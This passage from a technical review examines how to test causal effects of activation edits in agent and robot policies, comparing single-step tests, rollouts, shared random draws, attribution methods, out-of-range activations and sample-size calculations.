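With fresh draws, testing step 0 means redrawing every later step. Step 1 is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, and so is step 3, so the average outcome is 0.5 and the effect appears to be −0.5. Testing step 1 gives the same average for the same reason. The inert step 0 and the decisive step 1 thus have identical scores, and Mahale proves that this happens in every run of the chain. Steps 2 and 3 also have identical scores, because testing either one keeps a₁ at 1 and redraws step 3, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.

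Shared draws remove this confusion. Changing step 0 or step 2 leaves the other actions as they were, so the effect is exactly zero. When step 1 changes, u is still 0.77, so step 3 copies the new value and the average outcome is 0.5. To measure the direct effect of step 1, the researcher holds step 3 at its recorded value of 1. The average outcome is then 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25.

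Under fresh draws, we can also avoid mistaking an inert step for a decisive one by comparing many edited runs with many unedited runs instead of one recorded outcome. If step 0 keeps its recorded value and everything after it is drawn afresh, the average is again 0.5, so changing step 0 has no effect. If step 1 stays at 1 and step 3 is drawn afresh, the average is 0.95, so changing step 1 has an effect of 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45. This comparison may need more runs.

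### An exact zero from a step that matters

Suppose instead that u had been 0.95 in the recorded run. Step 3 then does the opposite of step 1, so the actions are 0, 1, 1, 0 and the outcome is 0.5. With shared draws, u stays at 0.95, and the outcome for any value of step 1 is

y = 0.5a₁ + 0.5(1 − a₁) = 0.5.

The total effect of step 1 is exactly zero because its direct effect and the effect carried by step 3 cancel. With step 3 held at 0, the average outcome is 0.25, which is 0.25 below the recorded one, so the direct effect is −0.25. The effect carried by step 3 is +0.25. The two cancel whenever u is 0.9 or more, which is about one run in ten. More test runs with the same u would also give a total effect of zero.

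The cancellation is exact only when the two weights are equal, but most of an effect can still cancel when they differ. If w is 0.6, step 1 in such a run has a direct effect of −0.3 and a total effect of −0.1.

Resampling can produce a zero for another reason. If q is 1, step 3 always copies step 1, so resampling its action always returns the one it already took. Resampling then gives step 3 an effect of zero even though the step contributes half of the outcome. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often resampling changed the action. Forcing the other action would avoid the problem.

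These false zeros matter most to someone who wants to explain one particular run, such as a rejected loan application. A researcher who wants the average effect of an edit can repeat the shared-draw test with many values of u. Starting from a₁ = 1, the effect is −0.5 in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the rest, for an average of −0.45. Comparing repeated edited and unedited runs with fresh draws gave the same figure, so sharing draws doesn't change the average effect.

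### Sharing draws between different texts

In the four-step chain, a shared u has a clear meaning. In a language model, it becomes less useful once the transcripts differ.

To choose a token, the sampler can divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then draws a random number and picks the token whose interval contains it. Suppose there are ten tokens with a probability of 10% each, and an edit raises the first to 15% and lowers the last to 5%. Samples from the two distributions could match up to 95% of the time. But with this method, reusing the same random number gives the same token only 55% of the time, because the longer first interval shifts all the boundaries between tokens up by 0.05.

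Mahale gives the general result. The best possible agreement between two distributions is

Σ_i min(p_i, q_i),

where p_i and q_i are the probabilities of token i in the two runs. A method called maximal coupling achieves this, but it needs both distributions at the moment of sampling. In one artificial example with 32 tokens, maximal coupling agreed 82% of the time and a shared random number about 41%. When the sampler first sorted the tokens by probability, agreement fell to 8.6%. The last two figures depend heavily on the example. With other vocabularies and distributions that differed by the same amount, a shared random number gave anything from 63% to 0.4% agreement. Mahale has not tested these methods on a language model.

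Two runs with the same seed can still use different random numbers at the same point in a game. If the edited agent writes a message that is one token longer, it uses one more random number, which shifts all of its later draws relative to the unedited agent's. Tying each random number to a fixed round and position prevents this. The paired runs in the repeated games had the same seed, but this alone doesn't guarantee that they used the same draws after their messages diverged.

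Turning off random sampling doesn't guarantee identical runs. Mahale cites a test in which a model that always chose its most probable token gave 80 different answers across 1,000 runs of one prompt, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The answers differed because the server's calculations changed slightly with the number of requests it processed together. A researcher should therefore repeat the unedited run before testing an edit. If a single edited run differs from an unedited one no more than two unedited runs differ from each other, the edit's effect can't be distinguished from ordinary variation.

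### Different divisions of the same effect

Mahale divides a total effect by measuring the direct effect and assigning the rest to later actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues, whose method passed peer review for ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, start with the later actions instead. Their formula is

total effect = effect through later actions − reverse effect through states.

The first term uses the later actions that would follow the changed action, but everything else develops as if the change had never happened. The second term starts from the changed run, restores the original action, keeps that run's later actions, and measures the difference this makes.

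The two methods agree when the outcome is 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₃. If a₁ changes from 1 to 0 and a₃ copies it, the outcome falls from 1 to 0, and each method assigns half of the fall to step 3. The methods can disagree completely when the effect of one action depends on the other. Suppose the task succeeds only if both actions are 1, so that y = a₁ × a₃. The total effect of the same change is still −1.

| Method | First measurement | Remaining part | Credit to the later action |
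|---|---|---|---|
| Mahale | Change step 1, hold step 3 at 1: −1 | 0 | None |
| Triantafyllou and colleagues | Hold step 1 at 1, change step 3: −1 | 0 | All |

Either change alone makes the task fail, so each method attributes the whole failure to the change it measures first. More data wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because both methods correctly predict every outcome. Anyone who claims that some share of an effect "went through" an agent's later actions therefore needs to state which method produced that share.

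Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested their method on a gridworld in which a language model instructed two agents that moved objects. They forced one agent to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the language model then sent that agent to the green delivery point. The method attributed all of the effect through later actions to the agent that moved and none to the language model, because the language model couldn't move anything itself. But the language model's new instruction sent the agent to a different place, so this is another case in which a step that mattered scored zero.

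Explaining a single run also requires an assumption about randomness. Suppose two treatments each succeed half the time. They might succeed with the same patients, so that switching treatments never changes the outcome, or each might succeed exactly where the other fails, so that switching always does. The success rates are the same in both cases, so they can't distinguish them. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that outcomes have a fixed order and that a higher random draw never leads to an earlier outcome in that order.

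A researcher can record a language model's random draws, but the order of the tokens in the sampler is arbitrary. Reordering them can change which token the same draw would have produced after an edit, even though every probability stays the same. The researcher can't record or repeat a live website's own randomness. Aghzal and colleagues add that this kind of decomposition assumes a known set of possible states and comparable runs, and their web agents had neither.

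## What the six cases show together about validity and cost

The table compares the four test designs for a run of T steps. It lists the number of passes through the network that each design needs for one edited and one unedited measurement.

| Design | What the researcher holds fixed | Effect it estimates | What can mislead | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | The state and any memory | Change in the next output | The chosen state may be untypical, and nothing follows from the output | 2 passes |
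| Fixed-history | Every recorded state | Change in the output at each step | The edited policy never sees the results of its own actions | 2T passes |
| One-time edit at step s, free run | Everything before step s | Total effect of a single edit | The answer depends on which step the researcher picks | 2T − s passes, plus the environment |
| Sustained closed-loop | The start | Total effect of keeping the edit on | Later steps compare different states, and the edit may simply break the network | 2T passes, plus the environment |

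The six groups of experiments fit into it as follows.

| Experiments | Designs | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in mazes and Sokoban | Single-step at every square; sustained | Single steps predict whole runs if the agent has no memory and the researcher can measure every state |
| Patches by Swann and colleagues | Single-step, then whole runs of retrained policies | Three connections are enough after retraining, but the patches never ran in a loop |
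| Sparse features in robot policies | Scores on recorded activations; sustained | A reconstruction with 99.9% of variance explained gave no successful runs |
| Constant and adjusted steering of robots | Fixed-history; sustained | The strongest constant speed steering cut OpenVLA's success from 71.4% to 1.9% without raising its speed |
| World models in *RolloutFaith* | One-time edit, free run | Corrections from real observations helped later frames, though the gain usually shrank |
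| Games between language models | Single-step; fixed-history; sustained | Granite hardly reacted to the current message in recorded games, but messages cut its switching by 73.5 points in live ones |

### What each kind of test does best

Single-step tests are most useful when several explanations predict the same behaviour. The test that exchanged the apple and banana could distinguish such explanations because nothing else had time to change. A rollout would have confounded them, because once the arm moves towards the wrong fruit, its camera images change too, and its success also depends on its grasp.

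Rollouts are most useful for testing whether an activation affects what the policy achieves. Jin and colleagues argue that a change in a robot's action doesn't by itself distinguish noise from a meaningful effect, because a robot completes a task only after many correct steps. Grant, Zhao and Wang go further and accept a feature as a mechanism only if it has the same effect in full rollouts.

This rule can reject real mechanisms. If k = 0.5, the constant push barely changes the moving point's late actions, even though the push still adds d each time. The rule can also accept false mechanisms, because an edit that stops the arm makes every task fail, whatever the edited feature normally does. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether the claim is that an activation influences the action or that a behaviour depends on the activation. Either can be true without the other, so they need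 different evidence.

### Two ways of leaving normal operation

An edit can give a network activations that it never produces unedited, and it can also lead a policy into states that it never reaches unedited. Adding a very large vector at one recorded step produces such activations without leading the policy into new states. Making a web agent click a different valid button may take it to a page it would never have opened unedited, but its network still processes that page normally.

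A strong edit that stays on for a whole run changes both the network's computation and the states the policy reaches, so a failed run doesn't show which change was responsible. One way to find out is to switch the edit off partway through, reset any memory to what the unedited network would have computed, and let the policy continue. If the policy usually fails from there, the state it had reached is enough to cause the failure. If it recovers, the failure depended on the edit staying on.

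In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed that ordinary edits easily produce abnormal activations. Suppose the normal activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. A patch might take the first neuron's value from the point (r, 0) and the second's from (0, r). The resulting point, (r, r), is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre. With enough patches, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. The researchers also measured such departures in language models for three common methods: adding an average difference, inserting a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns one or more directions along which to swap activations between runs.

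Some departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v has no effect on later layers. In other cases the edit produces the expected answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Grant, Han and colleagues constructed a network with three units that output zero unless their input is positive. The network answers A when the sum of their outputs is positive. Each normal A input activates either the first or the second unit, and normal B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between A and B to one of the B inputs raises the sum to 0.5, so the answer changes to A. But the whole 0.5 comes from the third unit, which outputs zero on every normal input. A researcher who checked only the answer would wrongly conclude that the added vector works through the units the network normally uses to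 recognise A.

The stray activity can also have no effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the example with a third answer, C, the edited network switches to C when a context value passes 0.75, rather than 1.25 without the edit. The researcher chooses the contexts in a single-step test, whereas the edited policy moves into new ones during a rollout. An edit with no visible side effects on recorded states could therefore have one at step 30 of a rollout.

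### Right answers from the wrong part of the network

In an ordinary network nobody knows which successful edits worked for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got round this by adding hidden units to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The simplest kind of hidden unit outputs

max(0, u·x − b),

where x is the activity it reads, u is a direction, and b is slightly higher than u·x on any of the test prompts. The unit therefore stays silent on every test prompt and can affect the answer only when an edit pushes the activity past b. To find out whether an edit depended on the hidden units, the researchers turned them off and checked whether the answer changed back.

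They ran about 1.4 million edits on two tasks, choosing "is" or "are" to match a noun and "he" or "she" to match a person. They then tested methods for detecting edits whose success came through hidden units. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success of this kind above a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5.

An obvious way to tell edits that worked through hidden units from genuine successes is to measure how far the edited activations are from normal ones. On the pronoun task, two such distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than guessing. Edits that worked through hidden units tended to be closer to normal activations than genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can change the answer through a hidden unit, while a genuine change often takes a larger edit.

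After the edit, their own method forces later units to stay within the range they have in normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. The method scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual units out of range. It did much worse when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A version that also compares combinations with similar normal runs raised most of these scores to between 0.73 and 0.85, but reached only 0.48 for one model on the pronoun task.

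Searching for an edit that works makes the problem worse. When the researchers trained DAS on models with the more visible kinds of hidden pathway, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly from those pathways. In the smallest model, a penalty for abnormal later activity cut this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. Learned robot controllers are also trained to find whatever works, so they may have the same risk, but nobody has run this test on them.

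Planting pathways tests what a method can detect but doesn't measure how common such pathways are. In unmodified models, the out-of-range check flagged at most 0.8% of successes from standard patches and steering. It flagged about 30% of successes for Qwen2.5-7B on the noun task when DAS was barred from using the most obvious directions. The low rates for standard patches and steering are reassuring only about individual units, because the check caught 80% to 94% of the visible planted cases but at most 2.6% of the in-range ones.

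The check is also harder to apply to a rollout because it requires a normal range for comparison. Once the edited run's states diverge from those in the recorded runs, the recordings may contain nothing similar. The researcher would have to run the unedited network on states from the edited run to find out what is normal there.

### Replaying recorded activations

Grant, Zhao and Wang came closest to the sustained patch that the apple and banana experiment lacked. They recorded a robot policy's activations during one task, then wrote them into the network at every step of a different task in a different scene. For π0.5, they overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the action expert at all 50 movement positions.

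Each step was scored by whether the movement was more similar to the recorded task or to the policy's usual movement in the new task, leaving out near-ties. Over 1,968 episodes, π0.5 followed the recorded task 99.6% of the time. SmolVLA scored 52.1%, about what a policy would score if its movements favoured neither task.

In tests on a physical arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 runs, the gripper went to the old position and closed on nothing or on whatever block was there. The researchers conclude that the activations encode a path to fixed coordinates and do not represent the object.

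But π0.5 has 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17, so these edits replaced the final layer's activations. Little processing remains after that layer, so new camera images have almost no influence on the movement. The arm would follow the old path even if earlier layers had located the object afresh at every step of the recorded run. This is formally a sustained closed-loop test, because the robot acts and receives new images, but the edit has largely cut the connection from those images to the actions. A better test of what the policy represents would inject activations only into earlier layers and let the later ones combine them with the current scene.

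A control that injected activations recorded during the same task has a similar limitation. Average success was 85.5% with injection and 89.9% without, so injection doesn't ruin the movements. The result also shows that a fixed recording can complete most of these tasks if the objects stay in place.

### Whether cheap measurements predict whole runs

Raghavan and Singh (2026), in *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, measured this directly for a different component, the estimator that works out a robot's position from wheel readings and occasional sightings of landmarks. They compared six estimators on a simulated wheeled robot following a looping path, using the same controller throughout, in 24 conditions with different sensor faults. They tested each estimator on recorded runs and then let it guide the robot.

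The table compares three scores computed from the recordings with the robot's distance from the path in closed loop. The last column shows the most that this distance increased when the estimator with the best score on the recordings was used instead of the one that worked best in closed loop.

| Score on recorded runs | Rank correlation | Wrong choice of best estimator | Largest cost of the choice |
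|---|---|---|---|
| Position error, with landmarks | 0.923 | 5 of 24 conditions | 3.5 cm |
| Heading error, with landmarks | 0.881 | 19 of 24 | 4.7 cm |
| Position error after 20 steps without landmarks | 0.774 | 18 of 24 | 12.1 cm |

Heading error correlates strongly with tracking error, but choosing an estimator by its heading error usually gives the wrong one. The correlation covers all 144 combinations of estimator and condition, including estimators that perform far worse than the rest. With normal sensors, the three best estimators had tracking errors of 16, 20 and 21 cm, and the other three had errors of 69 to 105 cm. Almost any sensible score can separate those two groups, but choosing the best estimator requires ranking the top three correctly.

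The 20-step test predicted less well than replay, although it looks more like a real run. The 20 steps were not too many, because the correlation over 80 steps was 0.90 when the estimator received landmark readings at every step. When it received none, the correlation was 0.32 and it chose wrongly in all 24 conditions. The useful test gave the estimator the same kind of information it would have in operation.

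Replay may also have done well because the controller usually kept the robot near the recorded path. It loses this advantage when an activation edit sends a policy into states that weren't recorded. In Kim and Park's robot tasks, immediate effects imperfectly predicted closed-loop effects. The slopes that Lorè and colleagues measured had a rank correlation of only about 0.4 with changes in live play.

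*RolloutFaith* measured the same world-model edits immediately and over the next eight steps, so the two tests can be compared directly. In its published results, the fitted editor with the largest immediate gain also had the largest sustained gain in five of the nine combinations of model and task. Choosing at random among ten editors would be right in about one. The best sustained gain was above 0.4 points in those five combinations and below 0.4 in the other four. Most of these gains are small compared with their uncertainty, but the pattern suggests that immediate tests are better at finding large effects than at ranking small ones.

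### How many rollouts a comparison needs

Suppose a policy succeeds with probability p₁ without an edit and p₂ with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of rollouts needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the chance of detection. Detecting a fall in success rate from 95% to 90% takes 7.85 × 0.1375/0.0025, or about 430 rollouts per group. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% takes about 1,560 per group, because outcomes vary most when success is about as likely as failure.

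Pairing reduces these numbers if the two runs share a starting state and random draws. Let a be the share of pairs in which the edit turns success into failure, and b the share in which it does the opposite. The number of pairs needed is then about

7.85 × [a + b − (a − b)²] / (a − b)².

Pairs with the same outcome in both runs add nothing to a or b. If the edit makes 5% of runs fail and rescues none, about 150 pairs are enough whether the unedited policy succeeds 95% or 50% of the time. If the two runs in each pair are independent, the formula gives the same numbers as before.

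Measuring a continuous outcome can also help, because success rates don't record how close each run came. Suppose success means an object ends within some distance of its target, and the error follows a bell curve. A fall in success from 95% to 90% then corresponds to a shift of 0.36 standard deviations in the error, while a fall from 50% to 45% corresponds to a shift of 0.13.

| Measurement | 95% to 90% | 50% to 45% |
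|---|---|---|
| Success, independent runs | 430 per group | 1,560 per group |
| Success, paired: a = 6%, b = 1% on the left; a = 10%, b = 5% on the right | 210 pairs | 460 pairs |
| Error, independent runs | 120 per group | 990 per group |
| Error, paired, correlation of 0.8 | 24 pairs | 200 pairs |

The savings in the last two rows depend on the edit shifting every run by a similar amount. If the edit has no effect on most runs but makes the robot drop the object in a few, average error may be a poor measure. A continuous outcome can also change when success doesn't, as when editing a feature made π0.5 lift a bowl higher.

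On a physical robot, 430 trials in each of two groups would take about 29 hours at two minutes per trial, including resets. Swann and colleagues ran 100 trials per policy on their arm, which is enough to detect a difference of about 19 percentage points with 80% probability. With their 3,000 simulated episodes per policy, they could detect a difference of about 3.6 points without using the pairing.

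A single patch takes much less computation than a rollout, but a large study may need many patches. The unrestricted MolmoBot can produce 21.5 action chunks per second on one H100 processor. If each of the study's 775,000 patches took as long as one chunk, they would take about 10 hours. A 30-second run needs about 56 chunks, so the patches would have used as much network computation as about 13,800 runs. Testing all 174 connection settings in closed loop, with 430 runs each, would take about 75,000 runs. The patches saved computation by narrowing these settings to a few worth testing in closed loop.

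Testing many settings also requires a stricter threshold. The simplest correction for 14 layers raises the number of runs needed per group from 430 to about 780 at each layer. Repeated measurements on the same task are also not fully independent. *RolloutFaith* used 229 edit points from 133 episodes and levels, so it averaged within each episode or level before averaging across them. Lorè and colleagues likewise estimated uncertainty by resampling whole games rather than the nearly 345,000 individual transitions in them.

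Edited and unedited runs can share computation up to the point where they differ. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) did this with language-model agents in a social-deduction game. The researchers changed the wording of one player's speeches, reused all model responses up to the first changed speech, and generated new ones after it. For each player and day, they also ran two unedited controls to measure how much the model's responses varied without an edit. Reusing the early responses saves computation and removes some of this noise, but the responses after the change still vary.

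### Randomising the edit at each step

In a sustained test, edited and unedited runs are in different states by the later steps. Randomising the edit at every step avoids this mismatch. At each step, the experimenter switches the edit on with probability p and off otherwise, regardless of the state. Over many runs, the steps with the edit on then have the same mix of states as the steps with it off, including states that earlier edits brought about.

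Health researchers use this design, called a micro-randomised trial, to test prompts from phone apps. Someone who gets a prompt to exercise may walk more that afternoon but pay less attention to the next prompt. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial in which 75 people will each have two decisions a day about whether to send them a prompt, from Monday to Saturday, for 36 weeks. In the first week, each available decision has a 50% chance of producing a prompt. Afterwards an algorithm adjusts the chance for each person but keeps it between 10% and 90%, so that researchers can still compare prompting with not prompting. Liu, Cho and colleagues designed the algorithm using data from an earlier micro-randomised trial.

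Let A be 1 if the edit is on at a given step and 0 if it is off, and let Y be an outcome soon afterwards. The average effect is

E[A·Y/p − (1 − A)·Y/(1 − p)].

For p = 0.5, this is the average outcome after edited steps minus the average after unedited ones. It estimates the effect of one edit in a run where about half of the earlier steps were also edited. A researcher can measure Y one step later, ten steps later or at the end of the run.

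On the line, each action changes the position from x to mx + Ad, plus any random push. Applying the edit once changes the position by d one step later, md two steps later and m²d three steps later. Adding these effects over 50 steps gives about 2d for k = 0.5 and 1,164d for k = −0.1, the same as in the sustained test. For a linear system, one set of randomised runs can therefore give both the immediate effect of the edit and the effect of leaving it on.

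A single-step test can also need less data. If the random pushes have standard deviation σ and d is 0.1σ, the immediate effect reaches twice its standard error after 1,600 randomised steps, or 32 runs of 50 steps, provided the analysis accounts for the position before each step. Unpaired rollouts with a sustained edit needed about 270 pairs to detect the final displacement.

Adding up the effects of single-step edits gives the wrong total when the edits interact. Suppose an edit makes the arm drop an object only if it stays on for ten steps in a row. If the edit is on at each step independently with probability p = 0.5, it stays on throughout a given ten-step stretch only once in 1,024 times, so the experiment would rarely observe the failure. Removing one feature in π0.5 did far more damage over a whole run than over a short stretch of it, which gives some reason for caution.

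After an edited step, a recurrent agent carries the altered memory into the next step, even if the edit is off by then. Language models usually store activations for text they have already processed. The experimenter can recompute these without the edit, so that only the words carry its effects forward, or keep them, so that both the words and the stored activations do. For a robot that predicts a chunk of movements at once, the random choice should apply to the whole chunk.

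None of the experiments in the table's six groups reports an analysis of this kind. Those with learned controllers may come closest to allowing one, because reinforcement learning usually tries random variations during training. If the researchers saved the edit strengths and their probabilities at each step, those records could be used for the analysis.

### An order for the tests

A researcher who wants to explain a behaviour can start with the cheap tests and stop when the evidence supports the intended claim.

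| Stage | What the researcher does | What a clear result supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeats the unedited run with the same starting state and seed | How much the outcome varies without an edit |
| 2 | Runs a single-step test on matched inputs, with control edits of the same size | The activation influences the next output in these states |
| 3 | Repeats the test on states from all parts of recorded runs and checks later units for abnormal activity | The influence extends through normal operation, with no sign that it depends on units outside their usual range |
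| 4 | Makes one edit and lets paired runs continue | The effect fades, lasts or grows after the edit ends |
| 5 | Keeps the edit on in paired rollouts, with a matched control edit, and measures the path as well as success | Keeping the edit on changes behaviour by this amount in this environment |
| 6 | Gives the edited policy the unedited run's states, or randomises the edit at each step | How much of the effect passes through later states, or at which steps the edit matters |

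Stage 4 can use short runs. If an error grows under replay but shrinks under replanning, then in Goyal's terms the policy is correcting it. This correction helps explain a strong result at stage 3 followed by a weak one at stage 5.

If stage 5 shows no change in success, the path measurements can help distinguish an edit that did nothing from one that the policy compensated for. If the range of uncertainty is wide, both remain possible, and the formula for n gives the number of further runs needed. If success falls to zero, a weaker edit is more informative than more runs at the same strength, because when every run fails, it is impossible to tell which part of the task depended on the activation.

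A negative result at stage 2 doesn't rule out an effect later. The activation may matter only when an object slips or a web page fails to load, and the chosen inputs may include neither. The researcher should therefore test a candidate on states from failed runs before dropping it, and should also include a few randomly chosen candidates at stage 5.

Someone who only wants a faster or more reliable policy can go straight from stage 1 to stage 5. A good result there justifies using the edited policy under the conditions tested, even if nobody knows why the edit works.
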